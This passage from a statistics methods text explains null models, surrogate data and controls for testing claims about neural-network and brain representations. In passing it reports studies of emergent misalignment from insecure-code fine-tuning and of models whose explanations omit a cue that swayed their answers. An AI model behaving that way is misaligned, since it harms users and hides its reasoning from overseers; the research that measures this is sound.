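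A random matrix with the same mean and variance as a trained matrix can still differ in how strongly it stretches its inputs. If the entries of a d-by-d matrix have mean 0 and variance σ², the squares of its singular values, which measure the stretching along different directions, add up to about d²σ². A random matrix spreads this total over many directions, so its largest singular value is about 2σ√d. A matrix that puts the whole total into one direction has a singular value of about σd. For d = 4,096, these values are 128σ and 4,096σ, and the largest singular value of a trained matrix can lie anywhere between them.

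Concentration in the singular values of the weight matrices affects the participation ratio of the activations and hence many similarity scores. To build a stricter null, a researcher could decompose each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, keep the singular values in Σ, and replace U and V with random orthogonal matrices. But if training produced the concentration that the researcher wants to explain, this null would contain the effect.

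Some scores are uninformative for an untrained network. One common test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and divides the resulting increase in prediction error by the increase from replacing them with zeros. A random network predicts badly whether its activations are original, reconstructed or set to zero, so Heap and colleagues interpret this ratio only for the trained network.

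Measures based on gradients have a similar problem. Training reduces the average gradient of the loss, so gradients in trained and untrained networks can differ greatly in size. A score that depends on this size would reflect how far training had progressed as well as the structure being studied. Cosines ignore size, and Nadaf uses them to compare gradients from different datasets, but they do not remove the other differences between a random network and a trained one.

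Random weights also remove too much when the claim concerns one stage of training, because they remove the effects of every stage. Nadaf argues that the persona subspace exists before narrow fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. The relevant comparison is the model just before that fine-tuning, which is the one Nadaf extracted the subspace from. That model had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned, so the result leaves open which of those stages produced the subspace, as Nadaf acknowledges. Finding out would require looking for the subspace in the model before instruction tuning.

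### Surrogates that match means and covariances

A random network changes the statistics of the activations along with the training. Surrogate data allow the opposite approach, which is to keep chosen statistics of the real activations wherever they came from, and to randomise the rest. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021) did this with recordings from mice in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, following an approach that Elsayed and Cunningham introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

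1. Arrange the data in a three-way table with one entry for each time, neuron and condition (a stimulus, for example).
2. Subtract means until the entries for each single time, neuron and condition average zero. Call the result Z.
3. Compute three covariance matrices. The one for time has the entries Σₙ Σ꜀ Zᵢₙ꜀Zⱼₙ꜀, where i and j are two times, n is the neuron and c the condition. The other two compare neurons and conditions in the same way.
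4. Among all probability distributions with the original means and, on average, the chosen covariances, find the one with maximum entropy. It is the most random distribution that meets these constraints, and it is Gaussian.
5. Draw many surrogate datasets from it, run the whole analysis on each, and compare the results with the real one.

The researcher first makes surrogates that match the data's covariance across time, then also across neurons, and finally across conditions. If the surrogates reproduce the observed structure after any step, the statistics matched so far are enough to explain it.

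In an invented example, two neurons respond to eight stimuli with firing rates r₁ = cos(ωt + φ) and r₂ = sin(ωt + φ), measured from their average. Each stimulus has a different phase φ, and the phases are evenly spaced around the circle. For all eight stimuli, r₁ changes at the rate −ωr₂ and r₂ changes at the rate ωr₁. A linear network model with a single set of connections therefore predicts the rates of change with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.

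| Data | Average R² of the network model |
|---|---|
| Surrogates matched for time | 0.07 |
| Surrogates matched for time and neurons | 0.07 |
| Surrogates matched for time, neurons and stimuli | 0.33 |
| Original | 1.00 |

Matching the covariance over time keeps the oscillation, but neuron 1 now leads for some stimuli and neuron 2 for others, so no single set of connections fits them all. Adding the covariance between neurons changes nothing, because the original neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable. Matching the stimuli makes the eight responses more alike, so one set of connections fits them better.

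The R² values behind the 0.33 average vary widely. With all three covariances matched, their 95th percentile is 0.90, which the original easily exceeds. An R² of 0.80 would not have passed, even though it is more than twice the average.

### An application to the auditory cortex

Bondanelli and colleagues analysed 2,343 neurons from three awake mice that heard 16 different sounds. Many neurons respond when a sound stops, and the question was whether these responses arise within single cells or from interactions in a network. In the single-cell model, each neuron has its own fixed time course, and the stimulus changes only how strong it is. In the network model, each neuron's rate of change depends on the activity of the others:

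drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼrⱼ

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. For one sound, the single-cell model fitted better, with an R² of 0.75 against 0.52. For all 16 sounds at once, its R² fell to 0.1, while that of the network model remained at 0.52.

But a network model has many adjustable connections, so it might fit any smooth, correlated data this well. To test this, Bondanelli and colleagues refitted the model to the three kinds of surrogates, using principal components instead of individual neurons. The model fitted the real data significantly better than every kind of surrogate, including those that matched all three covariances. The smoothness and correlations of the responses are therefore not enough to explain the fit.

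This does not prove that connections within the auditory cortex produce the responses. The model assumes that the cortex receives no input after the sound stops, but Bondanelli and colleagues note that the cortex may partly inherit the responses from earlier stages of hearing.

These surrogates are also Gaussian, whereas many artificial networks contain units that are never negative and are usually zero. If a measure depends on sparse activity, a network could score higher than its surrogates because of this difference alone.

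### Comparing with several nulls

Matching each additional covariance makes the null stricter. Nadaf's study also has a series of increasingly strict nulls, built from different training data. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To test whether the first training step already moves the model toward such answers, Nadaf measured the cosine between that step and the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for harmful answers.

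The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0000029 for a random direction, a ratio of about 6,600. But a first step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.0233, so the large ratio is not evidence of anything specific to insecure code. The strictest comparison used the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version had the larger effect in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and the difference was about 7% of the effect that both versions shared. Nadaf therefore claims only that, for the same code, the apparent intent matters.

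Kendiukhov (2026) applied a ladder on a much larger scale in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*. The paper mainly studied scGPT, a transformer that is trained on the gene activity of single cells and represents each gene as a vector. A system based on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how these vectors are arranged. Many were about whether the arrangement could help identify regulatory pairs, in which one gene controls the other.

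| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled features | The values in the gene vectors | Their arrangement |
| Shuffled labels | The vectors and the number of regulatory pairs | Which pairs are regulatory |
| Rewired neighbours | How many neighbours each gene has | Which genes are neighbours |
| Labels shuffled among similar pairs | The link between regulation and how strongly two genes are active together | Any further link between regulation and the vectors |

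About 40 of the 141 hypotheses (28%) had an effect in the expected direction. About 27 (19%) beat the main null chosen for them, and fewer than 15 (under 11%) beat the strongest null.

The size of a raw effect was a poor guide to whether it would survive stricter nulls. At least 15 hypotheses with large raw effects failed. One of them improved the AUROC, the type of score also used in the SAE tests, by 0.112, with gains in all six combinations of tissue and data split, but it beat its null in only one. A hypothesis about whether the genes that a regulator activates lie in different places from those it represses had a smaller gain, 0.094, but beat its null in every test. When Kendiukhov added more biological annotations to this second measure, the gain rose to 0.134, but the number of groups that passed fell to zero. The annotations were partly correlated with the structure that the nulls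 kept, so they improved the null scores too.

Genes that are active together tend to have similar vectors, whether or not one regulates the other. A distance measure based on random walks between neighbouring genes improved the prediction of regulatory pairs by 0.017. The gain shrank to 0.008 when measured against the null model that kept joint activity, and it was no longer significant in two of the three tissue datasets.

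A result that fails against a stricter null can be harder to interpret. Kendiukhov found more loops in the arrangement of genes than in shuffled vectors in at least 11 of 12 layers for each tissue dataset. None of 24 tests remained significant against the stricter null, which used rewiring, and Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours.

But rewiring can itself create loops. A network of 350 genes with 12 neighbours each has 2,100 links and 2,100 − 350 + 1 = 1,751 independent loops. Topological methods usually treat a triangle of three linked genes as filled in, so it does not count as a loop. After random rewiring we expect only about 220 triangles, which leaves more than 1,500 loops open. In the original network, a gene's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, so it should have many more triangles and fewer open loops. Depending on how the analysis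 used the rewired networks, the test against this null may have been too strict for any smooth arrangement of genes to pass.

### Beating the strongest null

Kendiukhov's strictest rule compares the score with all the nulls at once:

margin = s − max(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

where s is the observed score and each q is the 95th percentile of one null distribution. A finding passes if the margin is positive. The attraction of this rule is that nobody has to know which null is correct. If at least one of them keeps every nuisance factor, a score above the maximum is also above that null's threshold, so the false alarm rate cannot exceed 5%.

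The guarantee fails if each null keeps only some of the nuisance factors. Suppose two factors each add 0.05 to a score, and two nulls keep one factor each, with thresholds of 0.06. Together the factors produce a score of 0.10, which beats both nulls although there is no relationship. The researcher needs a single null that keeps both factors. The rule can also be too strict, since one null that contains the effect is enough to block every real finding.

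When Kendiukhov applied this rule in a final audit of the geometric signal, the average margin was −0.005. The margin was positive for immune tissue (0.012) and negative for two lung datasets (−0.008 and −0.023). Regulation in immune cells may be organised more clearly, or the databases may describe it better.

If all 141 hypotheses were false, about seven would still pass a single 5% threshold by chance. Kendiukhov's requirement that findings hold across tissues and data splits should reduce the number of such false positives. But the system chose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results, and many of them relied on the same geometric measure, so the hypotheses that survived can't be counted as independent discoveries.

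None of the nulls used an untrained scGPT. Shuffling the vectors can show that their arrangement is not random, but a network with random weights might produce part of the same arrangement from the gene activity in its inputs. The null that keeps joint activity controls for one important part of this effect. Repeating the surviving tests on the same cells, using scGPT with re-randomised weights, would show how much of the remaining structure requires training.

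## Checking the null and reporting the result

A p-value does not show whether its null model is wrong. Four checks can reveal most such errors: running the analysis on unrelated cases, running it on related cases, measuring the nuisance factor in the data and in the null, and repeating the test with a different null.

### Unrelated cases

A negative control is a case where the researcher knows there is no relationship. She runs the whole analysis, including any fitting or layer search, on many such cases and counts the false positives. A false positive rate well above the test's significance threshold usually means that the null lacks a nuisance factor.

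Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found such a failure while developing a test for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a language model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The test trains a linear classifier on each layer's activations to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. High accuracy alone proves little, because the two sets may also differ in topic or style. Braun therefore looks at how accuracy changes with depth:

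T = Σ wₗaₗ

where aₗ is the accuracy in layer l, and the weights wₗ rise with depth and add up to zero. If surface differences such as topic are equally easy to detect in every layer, T averages zero without contamination. Braun simulated uncontaminated models to see what happens when this assumption fails.

| Growth of surface separability with depth | False alarms with the fixed baseline | False alarms with a placebo baseline |
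|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 28% | 5% |
| 50% | 72% | 5% |

The placebo baseline comes from splitting the reference questions into two groups. The model has seen neither group, so any change in accuracy with depth must come from surface differences. Subtracting the placebo accuracies bₗ gives the corrected score:

T = Σ wₗ(aₗ − bₗ)

The split must reproduce the nuisance factor. Braun sorts the questions by a surface feature so that the classifier separates the two groups in the embedding layer about as well as it separates suspect from reference questions. A random split would produce two groups with no systematic difference at any depth, so the fixed baseline would pass that check and still fail on the real comparison. Braun recommends random splits for finding programming errors. The placebo groups must also be as large as the sets in the main comparison. In one simulation,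 groups half that size raised the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 22%.

The number of control runs limits how precisely they can estimate the false alarm rate. The percentages in the table are consistent with 60 runs per cell, so 5% is three false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. Sixty runs are enough to show that a rate of 72% is too high, but not to distinguish 5% from 10%. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on a 5% rate would be about 1.4 percentage points.

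Simulated controls can also miss problems in real data. Braun applied the corrected test to versions of a language model whose creators had inserted randomly chosen benchmark questions into the training data, either 7 or 50 times. One of the four tests gave p = 0.0075. But the placebo baseline is an estimate that depends on how the reference questions are split, and the permutation test had treated it as exact. Over eight splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the null distribution. Including both sources of variation makes the standard deviation √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as large, and p rises to 0.0745. The result was already suspicious because it came from a test with 7 copies, and neither test with 50 copies was significant. The baseline hardly varied in the simulations because the feature used for splitting closely tracked the real difference between the sets,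 but in real text that feature was only a rough proxy.

### Related cases

Braun's other simulator produced surface differences that faded with depth. The fixed baseline then gave no false alarms, but the test lost all its power. Revealing this failure requires a positive control, a case that the researcher knows to be related, because a negative control only tests for false alarms.

Reblitz-Richardson used a positive control when testing whether directions for refusing requests and making judgements lie in a three-dimensional subspace for moral concepts. The measurements came from the decision token, the last token before the model starts its answer. Each direction's score was the length of its projection onto the subspace divided by its full length. As the control, Reblitz-Richardson held out moral directions one at a time and scored them in the same way. In OLMo-3 they scored between 0.40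 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. If directions that certainly concern morality cannot exceed that threshold, a low score for refusal is no evidence that refusal is separate from morality.

The control failed because the participation ratio at this token is only 14.7. A typical random direction therefore has a projected length of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 on a three-dimensional subspace, so the moral directions score about as high as random ones. Standardising the units, which can repair a saturated null, lowered the threshold only to 0.52. The same control worked at tokens within the request.

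A rule based on the participation ratio would be quicker than a positive control but less reliable. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, also has a low participation ratio at its decision token, yet its moral directions scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the control as decisive and the ratio only as a warning.

Positive controls can also show where a fault lies. In a Llama model, swapping activations between paired requests changed the model's refusals erratically, which suggested that the intervention was broken. The same swap changed its moral judgements consistently, so the intervention worked. Refusal had little room to change because the model already refused 83–100% of the harmful requests.

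A positive control should be about as strong as the relationship the researcher hopes to find, because a test that detects the similarity between identical networks may still miss a modest one. Planting relationships of several strengths shows the weakest one the test usually detects. Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating this limit with every negative result. For example, the refusal and judgement directions in OLMo-3 had a cosine of at most 0.10 in absolute value, but the null's 95th percentile was 0.41, so even a cosine of 0.35 would not have been significant.

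### The size of the nuisance factor

Even when both controls give the expected results, the null may not match the data in the main comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports such a mismatch in a study of how language models explain their answers. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a cue, a sentence attributing a particular wrong answer to an expert. In three models, the cue raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation uses the cue anyway.

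The method was to find a direction in the activations that encodes which option the cue names, change the activations along it, and measure the effect on the first word of the explanation. An effect of 1 means the word probabilities moved as far as they would if the cue named another option. One null used covariance-matched directions, and the other used directions fitted after shuffling the option labels.

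In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component along the cue direction had a tiny effect (0.00047), but it was significantly larger than the effects of both kinds of null direction. Although all the directions had length 1, the edits being compared differed in size, because the size of an edit also depends on how much the activations differ along its direction. Edits along shuffled-label directions were 36–39% as large as those along the cue direction, and edits along covariance-matched directions were 8–9% as large.

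The shuffled-label directions had 16–23% of the cue direction's effect, below the 50% limit Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equally large edits would have produced roughly 42–65%, so the result might have failed with matched edits. Eftekharizadeh reports it as a pass under the original rule and also reports the mismatch in edit size.

A non-significant difference in the nuisance factor would not prove that the data and the null match. One reason, as Sassenhagen and Alday explain, is that the test is an inference about the wrong thing. A researcher who compares two lists of words can calculate exactly how much their average lengths differ, but a p-value concerns the larger populations the words came from.

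The test's result also depends on sample size. With 20 words per list, a test at the 5% level misses a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. With 2,000 words per list, it detects a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation almost nine times in ten. The researcher would often accept the short lists and reject the long ones, although the long ones are much better matched.

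It is more useful to report the size of the difference and its effect on the false alarm rate, as in the earlier example with participation ratios of 10 and 20.

### When two nulls disagree

If two nulls keep different properties and lead to different conclusions, the difference can help identify which property produces the score. Eftekharizadeh's largest effect came from Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the component along the cue direction had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. The covariance-matched directions had average effects between −0.0010 and −0.0003 in three runs, below the cue direction's effect each time. The shuffled-label directions had effects between 0.0017 and 0.0022, which is 61–76% of the cue direction's effect and above the 50% limit.

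The layer's covariance is therefore not enough to produce the effect, but directions fitted to shuffled labels produce most of it. Edit size does not explain this, because the shuffled-label edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the cue edits. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the test has not established that the explanation uses the cue, and points out that the covariance-matched null alone would have hidden the problem.

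However, the shuffled-label null may contain part of the effect, because its directions are still combinations of real differences between activations with different cues. With at most seven options, the differences between their effects span no more than six dimensions, and the fitted option effects account for about 95% of the variation in the activation differences. A shuffled-label direction should therefore lie mostly in the subspace where cues differ. It represents the wrong pair of options rather than no option. The result is good evidence that the effect is not specific to one pair, but weaker evidence that information about the cue has no effect. Another null could help, such as directions fitted to differences between two wordings of the same cue.

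Comparisons of results under different nulls should use the size of the effect above each null, not just its significance. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold but provide similar evidence against their nulls.

### Beating every null

Kendiukhov's rule that a score must beat every null can guard against false alarms, but it reduces power. The score must exceed the highest threshold set by any of the nulls, so adding a null can make a real relationship harder to detect, but never easier.

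Suppose a real relationship produces scores that vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the correct null has a threshold of 0.08, the test detects the relationship 98% of the time. If the researcher also requires scores to exceed the threshold of a second null, and that threshold is 0.11, perhaps because the second null contains some of the relationship, the power falls to 16%. It is usually better to choose one main null that keeps all the known nuisance factors and to report the others as further information.

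The opposite mistake is to try several nulls and report the one that gives the smallest p-value. The false alarm rate is then at least as high as that of the most lenient null. For the two unrelated series with strong autocorrelation, it would be at least 53% if row permutation were among the nulls tried. This can happen without dishonesty, because once a null has given a disappointing result, it is easy to find reasons why it is too strict.

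A researcher can avoid both mistakes by choosing the main null before she sees the main score, based on the claim and the controls. Eftekharizadeh fixed the nulls and thresholds in advance and divided the questions into three sets, the first for developing the method, the second for choosing the remaining settings and the third for the final test. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 in the second set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. In the final test the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. But testing on new data does not fix a null that lacks a nuisance factor, because the same error occurs again. If the researcher finds a flaw after seeing the main result, she should correct it, report both versions and explain the change.

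### What to report

Readers can judge a null only if they know what it fails to match. *What Would Falsify It?* is a good example. For the shuffled-label null, Eftekharizadeh lists what stays the same, including the questions, the layer and the fitting procedure, and then what differs, which is that shuffling created three to four times as many distinct pairs of options as the real data contained. Eftekharizadeh measured this in thousands of shuffles and confirmed that the fit always had enough information to estimate the directions. Eftekharizadeh also names a limitation that neither null addresses. Changing the cue changes both which option the expert supports and whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain.

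The template below applies the same approach to an invented comparison. A researcher gives models A and B the same 400 sentences, ten from each of 40 documents. She compares one layer from each model, chosen in advance, using mutual kNN with k = 10.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The two layers agree on something finer than which document a sentence came from |
| Type of question | Chance, not unusualness |
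| Null model | Shuffle B's sentences within each document |
| What the null keeps | Each model's activations, and which document each row belongs to |
| What the null destroys | The pairing of individual sentences |
| What the null fails to match | Sentence length and shared words, which could make the models agree |
| Match of the nuisance factor | 44% of neighbours come from the same document, both in the data and in the null |
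| Number of draws | 999 |
| Smallest possible p-value | 0.001 |
| Result | Score 0.31, null average 0.22, p = 0.001 |
| Effect size above the null | 0.09 |
| Negative control | The models read different sentences from the same documents: 9 false alarms in 200 runs (4.5%) |
| Positive control | The models read the same sentence in half the rows, which raises the score by about 0.02: detected in 192 of 200 runs (96%) |
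| Other null | Ordinary row permutation: average 0.025, with 200 false alarms in the 200 negative controls |

The null average can be checked with a short calculation. Each sentence has about 4.4 of its ten neighbours among the nine other sentences in its document. If these neighbours are independent between the two models, the models share about 4.4²/9 = 2.2 of them, which gives a score of 0.22. The average under ordinary row permutation is only 10/399, or about 0.025. The difference, about 0.195, is the part of the score that grouping alone can produce.

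The row on what the null fails to match shows the limits of the conclusion. The result is evidence that the models agree within documents, but not that they agree on meaning, because two models that encoded only sentence length could also pass. To rule out sentence length as the explanation, the researcher could swap each sentence only with others of similar length in the same document.

The positive control would matter even more if the score had been 0.22 and the p-value large. She could then report that the test would probably have detected a relationship that raised the score by 0.02, and that weaker relationships remain possible.
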